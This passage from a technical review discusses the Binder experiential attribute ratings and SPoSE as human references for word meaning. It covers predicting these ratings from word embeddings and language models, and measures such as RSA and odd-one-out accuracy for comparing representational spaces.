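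Participants rated the words on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each session, a participant rated one word on every attribute. The screen showed the word in a sentence that fixed its meaning, the question, and example words that would get high and medium ratings. For the Colour attribute, participants rated how much they thought of a noun as having a characteristic or defining colour, a verb as being associated with colour or a change of colour, and an adjective as describing a quality or type of colour. The scale ran from 0 ("Not At All") to 6 ("Very Much"), with a separate "Not Applicable" button. The instructions included a warning that some questions would be almost nonsensical, such as whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration.

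The difference in wording between nouns and verbs changes the meaning of some attributes more than it does for Colour. Participants rate a noun on Self by whether the thing is part of how they see themselves, and a verb by whether they typically do the action. Comparisons between nouns and verbs on such attributes are therefore slightly inexact. Ratings on Self and Practice also depend on the participant's own life, so a pianist would presumably rate "piano" much higher on Practice than most people.

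1,743 people completed 16,373 sessions. To remove careless answers, Binder and colleagues correlated each session's ratings with the average ratings for the same word and rejected the 1,097 sessions with a correlation below 0.5. This left an average of 28.6 sessions per word, with a range of 17 to 33.

The average correlation with the group was 0.785 in the retained sessions. Some of that agreement comes from easy ratings, since nearly everyone agrees that a comb is not an event and that a law has no taste. The rejection rule also does not distinguish careless participants from honest ones with an unusual idea of the word, but it removed too few sessions for this to matter much.

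### Zeros, merged scales and gaps

Binder and colleagues converted every "Not Applicable" answer to 0. A low score on Duration can therefore mean that the question makes no sense for the word, as with "shoe", or that the word names an event with no predictable length. The published averages do not distinguish these cases.

Participants rated hot and cold, smooth and rough, and heavy and light in separate questions. The researchers kept the higher rating in each pair as the score for Temperature, Texture or Weight, which reduced 68 questions to 65 attributes. A word rated 0.2 for hot and 5.5 for cold would get a Temperature score of 5.5, and so would a word with those ratings reversed, so ice and fire can have similar Temperature scores. Other opposites, such as Bright and Dark or Fast and Slow, are separate attributes.

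Some words were also never rated on certain attributes. Complexity means visual complexity, which makes little sense for verbs, so the 62 verbs have no score on it. The 39 adjectives have no scores on Practice or Caused. Together these gaps leave 140 of the table's 34,775 cells empty, or 0.4 per cent. They cover whole word classes, so they can't be treated as scattered missing answers. Filling them with 0 would record a judgement that the attribute is irrelevant, which no rater made. Researchers who want a complete table have to drop either the three attributes or all the verbs and adjectives.

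### What the vectors capture

The 65 attributes overlap little on average. Binder and colleagues measured the overlap with mutual information, scaled from 0 for independent attributes to 1 for identical ones, and the average over all pairs was 0.049. Pleasant and Happy were the clearest near-duplicates at 0.643, and the researchers suggest that one of them could be removed. Small and Weight reached 0.344, and Taste and Smell 0.264. Such overlaps affect any similarity computed from the ratings, because related information is counted more than once.

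Binder and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations between attributes. They analysed only the 496 nouns and verbs, since the adjectives lack two of the attributes. They kept a factor only if it explained more variance than factors from randomly shuffled data usually did. Sixteen factors passed this test and together explained 81 per cent of the variance. One factor, which they interpreted as eating and drinking, combined Taste, Smell, Head (actions with the face, mouth or tongue) and Toward (movement towards or into oneself). Others concerned negative emotion, communication, places and motion through space.

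Binder and colleagues propose that the remaining fifth of the variance reflects the complexity of people's knowledge, and they used all 65 attributes in their later analyses. Some of that variance is presumably noise in the ratings, so it isn't clear how much the full set of attributes adds to the 16 factors. The factors also depend on the words and questions used in the study.

To see whether the ratings reflect ordinary categories, Binder and colleagues compared the ratings with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that builds word vectors from counts of each word in each document. For every noun, they measured how much more similar it was to members of its own category than to other nouns, divided by the spread of the similarities. The average difference was 2.64 for the ratings and 1.09 for LSA. The similarities between nouns under the two methods correlated at only 0.31.

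This is a large advantage, but the attributes favor the ratings, since Music nearly defines the musical instruments and Landmark nearly defines the places. LSA also dates from the 1990s, so the result provides little evidence about newer text-based models.

The ratings did well even when the researchers gave the clustering algorithm no categories. When it sorted the 535 words into 28 clusters, all 30 animals ended up together, as did all 20 instruments. Edible plants joined manufactured foods, and furniture joined tools. A finer analysis paired "camel" with "horse", the only two animals in the set that people use for transport. No attribute covers transport, but both words had higher ratings than the other animals on Lower Limb and Benefit. The nearest-neighbour lists that the Medical College of Wisconsin provides with the ratings contain some odd results. The closest word to "airport" is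 "jungle", probably because both are large places with fixed locations and no attribute covers what people do there.

### Tests against brain data and reaction times

If the attributes reflect how the brain stores meaning, similarities computed from them should match similarities in brain activity. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* (Fernandino and Conant, 2023) describes an earlier test of this by Fernandino and colleagues, who recorded brain activity with functional MRI while people processed two large sets of nouns. They applied RSA with Exp48, a 48-attribute subset of the Binder ratings. Exp48 accounted for everything that word2vec or GloVe could explain in the similarity of the activity patterns, plus a further 17 per cent of the explainable variance.

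Fernandino and Conant then tested experiential, taxonomic and text-based accounts on reaction times. Their 31 participants saw a word for 150 milliseconds, then a mask, then a string of letters, and decided whether the string was a real word. People usually decide faster when the first word is related in meaning to the second, an effect called priming. Each of 210 nouns appeared in two sessions about a week apart, after a different first word each time, so the difference in reaction time showed which first word helped more.

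The researchers compared ten models, including taxonomic ones, which computed similarity from category hierarchies, and text-based ones such as word2vec, GloVe and FastText. Nearly all predicted priming about as well as the noise in the data allowed, which makes them hard to rank. However, Exp48 still predicted priming after the researchers statistically removed any other model's predictions, while no taxonomic or text-based model did so after they removed Exp48's.

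Ratings might have an advantage simply because people produced them while thinking about meaning. To test this, Fernandino and Conant built a control model from 12 other ratings that do not clearly correspond to major brain systems, and it predicted priming less well than almost every other model. This supports the choice of attributes in Exp48 but raises doubts about the full list of 65 Binder attributes. Eleven of the 12 control ratings have close counterparts in that list, including Path, Dark and Happy. Both researchers co-wrote the 2016 paper, so the original team now seems to regard part of its list as weakly tied to major brain systems.

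A small later study from outside that team had similar results. In *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026) scanned eight healthy adults and six people with language impairments from a stroke while they looked at 57 pictures and silently thought of each item's features. The correlation between the similarity of brain activity and Exp48 averaged 0.13 in both groups, compared with 0.08 for word2vec and about zero for the taxonomic model. After correction for multiple tests, the Exp48 result was significant only in the healthy group. The task may also have favoured Exp48, because participants were thinking of features and Exp48 is made of them.

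Other brain studies give text-based models a larger role. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* reports that text-based models matched activity in left inferior frontal and anterior temporal areas, while experiential and combined models matched it in left precentral and posterior temporal areas. For action words, both kinds of model fitted parts of the left frontal and temporal cortex. For object words, only the experiential and combined models fitted two further areas. Swiderski and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Tong and colleagues, in which the three kinds of model predicted activity in partly different regions. The experiential account has good support, but the brain probably stores meaning in other formats too. The priming and stroke studies used fixed word vectors as their text-based models, so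 they don't show that the ratings would beat a current language model.

### The same attributes in Mandarin

Attributes that reflect the human brain should work in any language. Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, tested this by translating all 535 words and the questions. They replaced "banjo" with "erhu", a Chinese string instrument, and added a suffix to some adjectives so participants would not mistake them for another part of speech. With 15 sets of ratings per word, the Mandarin and English ratings correlated at 0.68 on average across words and 0.59 across attributes.

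Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, released a second version with 30 to 35 sets of ratings per word. It keeps the 68 original questions separate, so hot and cold have their own columns. They compared 59 attributes with English, leaving out the three merged ones and the three with gaps. The average correlation was again about 0.60. Since doubling the number of raters hardly changed it, noise in the Mandarin averages is probably not the main reason the languages differ.

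Individual attributes varied widely around this average. Shape, Colour, Pattern, Social and Pleasant all correlated above 0.75 across the two languages, while Away and Surprised were close to zero. As a group, attributes of space and time had the lowest correlations. Their neural basis was also among the least certain, which may explain the result, but the questions themselves may also be responsible. "Associated with movement away from you" is hard to judge in any language, and a small change in translation could alter what people think it means.

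Individual Mandarin raters also seem to have agreed with each other much less than English raters did. Peng and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.19 between raters' profiles for a word. The English figure of 0.785 compares each person with a group average, which is much easier to match, but it still implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between two typical people. Averaging the Mandarin ratings offsets much of the disagreement. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, the mean profile of 30 raters who correlate at 0.19 has a reliability of about 0.88. Raters agreed more on concrete words than on abstract ones, with correlations of 0.37 for "cucumber" and 0.04 for "theme". So, at least in Mandarin, people agree least on the ratings of abstract words, which SPoSE cannot supply.

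### How the two references differ

| | Binder attributes | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | A word in a sentence | Three photographs without captions |
| Concepts | 535 nouns, verbs and adjectives, including abstract ones | 1,854 nameable objects |
| What people do | Rate one attribute at a time | Pick the odd one out |
| Dimensions | 65, chosen before the ratings | 66, learned from the choices and named afterwards |
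| Meaning of a high score | People say this kind of experience matters to the concept | The object is more similar to others that score high |

Whether people judge words or photographs affects what a dimension can mean. SPoSE has a dimension for red, which separates a photographed strawberry from a photographed lemon. Both should score high on the Binder attribute Colour, because both have a typical colour. A network's direction for "red" would therefore have a counterpart in SPoSE but no direct one among the Binder attributes. The same is true of metal and wood, for which the Binder list has only general attributes such as Texture and Weight.

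The Binder attributes are better suited to concepts that a photograph can't show. "Agreement", for example, scores low on nearly all the sensory attributes but high on Social, Communication and Consequential. Abstract and concrete nouns had significantly different average ratings on 57 of the 65 attributes. The two references also have few concepts in common, so researchers can use only one of them for most concepts.

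Rating an attribute requires introspection, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are subjective. They argue that asking about every attribute prevents omissions, since people who list a dog's properties from memory rarely mention that it has blood or can move. The odd-one-out task avoids this kind of introspection because participants do not have to explain their choices. It also weights properties by their effect on choices, whereas the Binder ratings have 15 columns for vision and one for taste, regardless of how much each matters to people's judgements. The priming result best addresses the concern about introspection, because the ratings predicted reaction times in a task that did not ask about meaning.

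Fixed axes are convenient because every new word or language gets the same 65 columns, which do not change from run to run as some SPoSE dimensions do. Researchers can also extend the ratings without new participants. *SCRIBE*, for example, averages the answers of four language models.

The drawback is that researchers can find only what they ask about. Factor analysis can merge attributes but cannot add a missing one. Binder and colleagues give the example of male and female. Sensory, emotional and social experience might separate men from women, but it cannot explain what male animals, plants and electrical connectors have in common. Combinations of attributes sometimes fill such a gap, as with the camel and the horse, but only when the missing property correlates with properties on the list. SPoSE has a similar limit, because people comparing photographs of objects have little reason to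 think about how long something lasts or what caused it. No amount of such data is likely to produce a dimension for Duration or Caused.

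## Predicting human feature vectors from word embeddings

The Binder ratings cover only 535 words. Each word took about 30 rating sessions, so covering 40,000 words would take over a million. Word embeddings take far less work to produce and exist for hundreds of thousands of words. Researchers therefore use the rated words to learn a map from embeddings to ratings, then apply it to unrated words. The predicted vector has the same 65 features as a human rating vector, but its information about the new word comes only from text.

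### Learning the map

The simplest map is linear. Each attribute has a constant b and one weight for each embedding dimension, and these are the same for every word. A word's predicted rating on an attribute is b plus the weighted sum of the word's embedding values.

Choosing the weights is difficult because there are so few rated words. With 300 weights per attribute and about 500 words, ordinary regression has enough freedom to fit accidents in the ratings. The larger version of BERT, a language model from 2018, produces 1,024 numbers per word, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly. Ridge regression limits this freedom by penalising large weights:

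Loss = Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·eᵢ)² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first sum runs over the rated words, where yᵢ is the human rating and eᵢ the embedding. The second runs over the weights. If every column is first centred on its average, the solution for all 65 attributes at once is

W = (EᵀE + αI)⁻¹ EᵀY

E contains the embeddings and Y contains the ratings, with one row per word, and I is the identity matrix. Setting α to zero gives ordinary regression. As α grows, the weights shrink and every prediction moves towards the attribute's average. With a single embedding column, the formula reduces to w = Σey / (Σe² + α), so if both sums are 10, the weight is 1 when α = 0 and 0.5 when α = 10.

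A map can reproduce the ratings it learned from and still fail on new words, so researchers test it by cross-validation over words. In leave-one-out cross-validation, they fit the map to all the words but one, predict that word's ratings, and repeat this for every word. In five-fold cross-validation, they hold out a fifth of the words at a time. Both methods probably overestimate slightly how well the map predicts new words. The Binder list has so many animals that a held-out animal nearly always has close relatives among the training words, but a new word from a category missing from the list would not.

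### Scoring by attribute and by word

Researchers score the predictions in two ways. They can correlate the predicted and human ratings across words for each attribute, then average over attributes. Or they can correlate the ratings across attributes for each word, then average over words.

Per-word and per-attribute scores can differ widely because some attributes have much higher ratings than others. Suppose the average ratings are 4 for Vision, 2 for Social and 1 for Taste, and a map predicts these averages for every word. If the human ratings for "chair" are 5, 1 and 0, the prediction has the right order and gets a perfect rank correlation for that word. But the map's Vision prediction is the same for every word, so it doesn't separate words with high Vision ratings from words with low ones. Conversely, a map that makes every Social rating exactly 3 points too high gets a perfect score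 for that attribute but distorts each word's profile.

In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) replaced the embeddings with random numbers to get a baseline. The average correlation between predicted and human ratings was −0.01 by attribute but 0.20 by word. A by-word score therefore means little without a random baseline, and the by-attribute score is better evidence that the embeddings contain information about the human ratings.

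### From word2vec to BERT

In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) trained word2vec, GloVe and an older count-based method on two collections of text, producing six sets of embeddings. He then fitted a linear map and a small neural network to each set, leaving out one word at a time. The best average correlation by attribute was 0.634, from word2vec vectors and the neural network. The linear map reached 0.598 with the same vectors. The same attributes tended to be easy or hard to predict in all 12 combinations of embeddings and map.

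Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, compared five ways of predicting human feature ratings from GloVe word vectors. They trained each model on 95 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the human ratings that the predictions account for. Ordinary linear regression scored only 0.03 because it overfits badly with so few words. Ridge regression scored 0.29 and a four-layer neural network scored 0.61.

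The gap between the last two scores suggests that the relation between embeddings and ratings is far from linear, but the ridge score looks too low. Chersoni and colleagues used another linear method, partial least squares, which first compresses the embedding into a few directions that help predict the ratings. It accounted for 46 per cent of the variance with their GloVe vectors and up to 59 per cent with others. The ridge penalty in the earlier comparison may have been a poor choice.

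Turton and colleagues then predicted all 65 attributes for 39,707 words. Since nobody had rated these words on the Binder attributes, they checked whether the predicted attributes correlated with one another as they do in the human data. The two patterns were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.985 for matching attributes. This is weak evidence, because a map trained on the human ratings will tend to reproduce their correlations whatever words it receives. They also compared the predicted attributes with 11 sensory and motor ratings that people had given to the same words. The correlations between the two sets resembled those in the original word set, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. This is more convincing, though it still gives little indication of how accurate any single word's vector is.

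The researchers also compared the predicted vectors with human judgements of word similarity. Their source embedding was Numberbatch, which adjusts word2vec and GloVe vectors using a network of facts that people compiled. These are the correlations with human judgements on three sets of word pairs:

| Word pairs | Predicted Binder vectors | Numberbatch | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
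| SimLex-999 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| SimVerb | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The predicted vectors did worst on WordSim-353, which gives high scores to associated pairs such as "law" and "lawyer". The predicted features of these two words are very different, since a lawyer is a person and the law is an abstraction. On the other two sets the predicted vectors beat word2vec and GloVe, but they never beat Numberbatch, so turning its 300 numbers into 65 readable ones evidently loses information.

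A fixed embedding also has only one vector for "arm", whether the word refers to a limb or a weapon, while BERT produces a different vector for each occurrence. In *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020) averaged BERT's vectors for each word over 250 random sentences and reached an R² of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for Numberbatch. When they chose ten sentences per word that used it in the intended sense, R² rose to 0.73, and to 0.74 with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. But they used the ratings to identify the intended sense, so the choice of sentences gave the map a little human information about the words it was supposed to predict.

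To test context directly, they used 774 property-object pairs that people had rated on the five senses. "Abrasive" has a touch rating of 4.81 in "abrasive sandpaper" but 2.37 in "abrasive lava". Predictions from BERT's vector for the property in each pair had an average R² of 0.73, compared with 0.61 when they averaged the property's vectors over its two pairs. BERT's vectors therefore carry information about how an object changes the meaning of a property, at least for the senses. They could not test this on the full set of 65 attributes because there were no human ratings of words in varying contexts for that set.

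Chersoni and colleagues compared ten embeddings using leave-one-out predictions. Average correlations by attribute ranged from 0.69 for GloVe to 0.77 for both BERT and a version of word2vec trained on grammatical relations. For BERT's predictions, the closest of the 534 human vectors belonged to the right word 30 per cent of the time, and the right word was among the ten closest 76 per cent of the time. BERT did no better than the grammatical word2vec on the attribute correlations, and Chersoni and colleagues suggest that its real strength is tracking how meaning varies with context.

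### Which attributes text predicts well

Utsumi found the highest correlations for attributes concerning causes, thinking, social life and attention, and the lowest for space, time and taste. Chersoni and colleagues also predicted causes, thinking and social life well, and space and time poorly, but taste was among their best-predicted attributes. Turton and colleagues, using BERT, predicted taste better than any other attribute, so Utsumi's result for taste seems to be the exception.

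The results for emotion are less clear. Utsumi was surprised that word embeddings predicted emotion attributes less well than social ones, and took this as support for theories in which people need direct emotional experience to learn abstract concepts. But Chersoni and colleagues found good correlations for emotion, so this is not a strong argument.

Averages over whole groups of attributes hide large differences within them. These are some of the highest and lowest R² values that Turton and colleagues obtained with the larger BERT and the chosen sentences:

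| Predicted well | R² | Predicted badly | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 0.93 | Dark | 0.39 |
| Human | 0.90 | Slow | 0.47 |
| Biomotion | 0.88 | Bright | 0.53 |
| Face | 0.87 | Away | 0.57 |
| Shape | 0.86 | Number | 0.59 |

Visual attributes are among both the best and the worst predicted in the table. Spatial attributes are also mixed, since Landmark reached 0.84 while Away was one of the worst. The results therefore don't divide simply into abstract attributes that text captures and sensory ones that it misses. Taste, Human and Face largely follow category boundaries, and embeddings are good at separating foods or people from everything else. Dark and Slow cut across categories, which probably makes them harder to predict. Noise in the human ratings would also lower R², whatever the embedding contains.

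Accuracy also depends on the type of word. Utsumi's predictions were good for words that refer to people or to mental and social actions, but poor for many groups of adjectives and verbs. Utsumi suggests that the poor predictions may be due to the training set containing so few of these words.

### Regression and prompting in two languages

A large language model can also answer the rating questions directly, without a regression from word vectors to ratings. Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 59 attributes that their English and Mandarin ratings share. For the regression, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 500 Wikipedia sentences and used ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation. For the prompting, they gave the models questions based on the human survey, with one example of a high rating and one of a medium rating. They also trained a regression on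 one language and tested it on the other, using a multilingual version of BERT.

| Average correlation with human ratings | English, by attribute | English, by word | Mandarin, by attribute | Mandarin, by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | −0.01 | 0.32 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Best regression within the language | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on the other language | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
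| Prompting GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Prompting Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The English regression used ordinary BERT and scored 0.62. Chersoni and colleagues obtained 0.77 with a larger BERT, a different regression method and all 65 attributes, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave higher correlations than regression in three of the four columns. Peng and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-4o had seen the Mandarin ratings in training, because they were first released in late summer 2023. But the English ratings have been public since 2016, so the English scores may partly reflect memorization.

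GPT-4o also used the rating scale differently from the Mandarin participants. Its mean squared error in Mandarin was 2.14, compared with 0.65 for the best regression and 0.73 for random vectors. Always guessing close to the average would have given smaller errors, even though GPT-4o ranked the words better. Regression avoids this problem because it learns the scale from the human ratings.

Training on one language and testing on the other would be most useful for languages without ratings. The by-attribute correlations of about 0.35 are far above the random baseline, and the human ratings in the two languages correlate at only 0.60. But the by-word correlations are only slightly above the baseline, and the squared errors are larger than the baseline's in both directions. The random vectors have an advantage here, because the regression on them still learns the average profile of the target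 language. Even so, the results suggest that a map from another language can help rank words on an attribute but predicts the actual ratings poorly.

Results for single attributes were better where people's ratings agreed more. For prediction from Mandarin to English, they ranged from −0.12 for Away to 0.60 for Biomotion. Mandarin and English speakers hardly agree on Away, so a map trained on one group's ratings is unlikely to predict the other's.

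### Reading a feature off a line

Semantic projection does not need to be fitted to human ratings. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) draw a line in the embedding space between words with opposite meanings, such as "small" and "large", and see where other words fall along it. In an invented example with two dimensions, if "small" is (1, 3) and "large" is (3, 2), the line has the direction (2, −1). The dot product with this direction is 0 for a mouse at (1, 2) and 5 for a horse at (3, 1), so the horse counts as larger. Grand and colleagues calculated their direction by averaging the nine pairwise differences between three words for small and three for large.

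They tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or cities by cost, using GloVe vectors and ratings from 25 people for each combination. The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47, and almost half were above 0.5. The correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. People generally agreed well with one another (the median reliability of the ratings was 0.94), so noise in the human data explains little of why the correlations weren't higher.

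Both ends of the line are necessary. With only one end, such as the words for "large", the median correlation fell to 0.06. A likely reason is that "large" and "small" have much in common, including the contexts in which people talk about size, and subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share.

The median of 0.47 for semantic projection is lower than the 0.77 from regression, but the task is harder. Grand and colleagues ranked items within a category, whereas a regression over all the Binder words can raise its score by separating foods from furniture. However, semantic projection works only for features with two opposite ends. Many Binder attributes measure how much a kind of experience matters to a concept, and in that sense Taste and Landmark have no obvious opposites.

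### Predicting SPoSE values for new images

The same approach extends SPoSE to new pictures. SPoSE's vector for an apple describes a single photograph, so if that apple is red, the vector will be wrong for a green one. Contier and colleagues needed values for individual images to explain the brain activity of three people who had seen 8,740 different photographs.

They passed the 1,854 original photographs through CLIP and recorded the activations in the final layer of its image encoder. For each of the 66 dimensions, they fitted a ridge regression from the activations to the SPoSE values, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. They then applied the 66 regressions to all 26,107 images in THINGS. The new values predicted brain responses better than the original ones for all 66 dimensions.

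This is good evidence that the predicted values contain information about the individual images, because the predictions did not use the brain recordings. Contier and colleagues warn, however, that the predictions may work better for some dimensions than for others, and suggest measuring the values for each image directly. The predictions are probably weak at fine distinctions within a category, because the regressions are trained on one photograph per object and the training data therefore don't show how one apple differs from another.

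### Shrinkage towards the mean

Predicted vectors also tend to lie closer to the average than measured ones, because the map cannot account for all the variation in the ratings. If the predictions are well calibrated, their variance is R² times the variance of the human ratings. With an R² of 0.61, the standard deviation of the predictions is 78 per cent of that of the ratings. The ridge penalty can shrink the predictions further.

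Shrinking predicted ratings toward the average makes concepts look more alike. Suppose two words have the ratings (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the average of both attributes is 3. Their cosine similarity is 0.38. If a map moves both words halfway to the average, they become (4, 2) and (2, 4), and the cosine similarity rises to 0.80. Subtracting the averages first removes this effect, since the cosine similarity is then −1 both before and after the shrinkage. Without that step, predicted words will look unusually similar to one another in a table that mixes measured and predicted vectors.

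Centring doesn't correct uneven shrinkage, which gives relatively more weight to the attributes that the embedding predicts best. With R² values of 0.93 for Taste and 0.39 for Dark, calibrated predictions keep 93 per cent of the variance in Taste and 39 per cent in Dark. Differences in taste then affect the similarities much more, relative to differences in darkness, than they do in the human data. Rescaling every column to its original spread would restore the balance but also enlarge the errors in the badly predicted columns.

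### When a predicted vector can stand for people

The most serious problem arises when researchers use predicted vectors as the human side of a comparison. With a linear map and centred data, the dot product of two predicted vectors is

ŷ₁·ŷ₂ = e₁ᵀ W Wᵀ e₂

The human ratings determine W, which sets how much each direction in the embedding affects the predicted ratings. The positions of the two words, e₁ and e₂, come entirely from the embedding. If two words have the same position, their predicted ratings are identical, however differently people would rate them.

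Language models also learn from text, so their agreement with feature vectors predicted from word embeddings may show only that two text-trained systems agree. For example, if text seldom indicates whether something is slow, the embedding and the language model will both tend to miss that feature, and their shared error will be counted as agreement with people. The problem is worst when the vectors come from the model being tested, but it remains when GloVe is used to build the reference for a newer model.

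Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, gives a rule for deciding whether a vector can serve as a human reference: "The test is provenance, not format". A 66-dimensional vector qualifies if it was fitted to human judgements, but not if it was fitted to text. Huynh states the rule while explaining why SPoSE can serve as an independent reference in a study of language models playing a communication game. In that study, the models' choices depended reliably on the item in all 21 combinations of a model and a scoring rule, but only a reference computed without the models could reveal that in 8 of them the choices could not be distinguished from random ones on the measure of interest.

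Predicted Binder vectors fall between Huynh's two cases, because the map was fitted to human ratings but its inputs come from text. For an unrated word, all the information specific to that word comes from text, so its predicted vector should count as text-derived when the system under test is a language model. Numberbatch is a partial exception because people compiled some of the facts it uses, though those facts are not ratings. The CLIP-based SPoSE values have a similar problem as a reference for CLIP or other networks trained on images and captions.

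Chersoni and colleagues give a good reason to make the predictions anyway. They want to find out what an embedding encodes, as neuroscientists do when they decode the content of brain activity. They do not propose to replace embeddings with predicted ratings or to treat the predictions as human data. If a map predicts the human ratings of words it was not fitted on, the embedding must contain information related to those ratings, since the random baseline shows that the map could not have done this by itself. This argument is sound because the test uses real human ratings. It shows that the information is available in the embedding, though a network may use the embedding without using this information.

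Predicted attributes also help describe what a classifier has learned. Chersoni and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise kinds of words and found that the predicted attributes with the largest weights were Face, Body, Human, Speech and Biomotion for animate nouns, and Taste, Temperature, Smell, Head and Practice for cooking verbs. Here the attributes serve as readable labels for the content of an embedding, and they don't need to match what people would have said about each word.

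Predicted values are also safe for choosing words to study, or for explaining independent data such as the brain recordings of Contier and colleagues. But a claim that a language model organises concepts as people do needs measured human ratings or choices for those concepts. Researchers who use predicted vectors for additional words should at least report the results for the measured words separately. They should also check whether the model matches the predictions better than it matches the raw embedding used to make them, because if it doesn't, the human ratings have contributed nothing to the match.

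## How spaces with different dimensions are compared

A SPoSE vector has 49 or 66 numbers and a Binder vector has 65, while the VGG-16 layer that Mahner and colleagues used has 4,096. Nobody can subtract a vector of one length from a vector of another, and even when the lengths match, the first numbers may concern different properties. Researchers have five main ways round this:

| Measure | What researchers compare |
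|---|---|
| RSA | The similarity of every pair of items |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | The answers that follow from the similarities |
| Linear regression | The human dimensions and the best predictions of them from the network's vectors |
| Dimension matching | Single columns of the two spaces |
| Gromov-Wasserstein alignment | The arrangement of the items, without being told which is which |

The same two spaces can agree on one measure and disagree on another, because every measure leaves something out.

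### RSA: correlating the similarity matrices

For RSA, researchers need vectors for the same n items in both spaces. They compute a similarity matrix H from the human vectors and another, M, from the network's. They then list the entries above the diagonal of each matrix in the same order and correlate the two lists:

RSA score = corr(Hᵢⱼ, Mᵢⱼ) over all pairs i < j

The number of dimensions stops mattering after the first step. For the 1,854 THINGS objects, each list has 1,717,731 entries.

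Researchers still have to choose how to correlate the lists and how to measure similarity. Pearson's correlation is highest when the two sets of similarities lie on a straight line. Spearman's uses only their ranks, so stretching a network's large similarities without reordering them doesn't change it. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the cosine between a language model's vectors captured similarity of meaning, while a rank correlation between the same vectors also reflected association, such as the link between coffee and a cup.

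Redundant attributes distort the cosine similarity between concepts. Two concepts with attribute vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71. If a questionnaire covers the first attribute three times in different words, the vectors become (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the cosine rises to 3/(√3 × 2), or 0.87, although the extra questions add no information about the concepts. Some of the Binder attributes overlap in this way, such as Pleasant and Happy, so an RSA score against them partly reflects how often the researchers asked about the same thing.

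Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, point out that two networks may contain the same kinds of unit but different numbers of copies of each. The networks then hold the same information, but their similarity matrices can differ arbitrarily. Regression avoids this problem because it can divide a unit's weight among its copies.

A property can also have little effect on the similarities because the network encodes it weakly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one, and got both right on new inputs. But in the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent. By RSA, this network looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy feature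 and very different from those that had learned only the hard one.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports the original experiments, including a stranger case in which two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, over two sets of features, appeared less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. The 2024 paper used Euclidean distances, which depend heavily on variance. A network could therefore rely on a property that people also use without this raising its RSA score much.

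Deep linear networks can compute the same function with many different weight settings. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that the RSA score between two networks that compute the same function varies unpredictably with their weights, unless a further constraint forces a unique similarity matrix.

An RSA score is also a single number, so it can't show which dimensions agree. To examine their score of 0.55, Mahner and colleagues added the network's dimensions one at a time and measured how much of the variance in the human similarity matrix they explained together. It took 40 of the 70 dimensions to reach 95 per cent of the variance that all 70 explained, so the agreement came from many dimensions.

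The score also mixes coarse and fine structure. If a list has 20 categories of equal size, only about one pair in 20 falls within a category. A network that separates animals from vehicles but jumbles the animals can therefore score nearly as well as one that arranges the animals as people do.

The 1.7 million pairs are not independent, because each object appears in 1,853 of them, so a test of whether a score is above chance can't treat them as separate observations. Researchers can instead shuffle the object names in one space many times and compare the real score with the shuffled scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a corrected score based on this method. It is 0 for any result below a high percentile of the shuffled scores and 1 for perfect agreement. The correction is meant to remove distortions that come from the width and depth of the networks.

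### Odd-one-out accuracy: comparing answers

Researchers score a network's odd-one-out choices against people's:

Accuracy = triplets where the network's pair is the pair people kept / all triplets

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the network's most similar pair, because it nearly always did as well as the dot product or better. Accuracy ranges from the level of guessing to a noise ceiling of about 67 per cent, so an accuracy of 60 per cent is close to the ceiling.

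The measure does not account for how close each decision was. It also compares only pairs that share an object, so no triplet directly tests whether the salmon is closer to the cow than the spoon is to the fork.

Distinctions within a category affect the score even less in triplet comparisons than in RSA. With 20 equal categories, all three objects come from the same category in only about one triplet in 400. A network could therefore order the animals very differently from people and still score almost as well.

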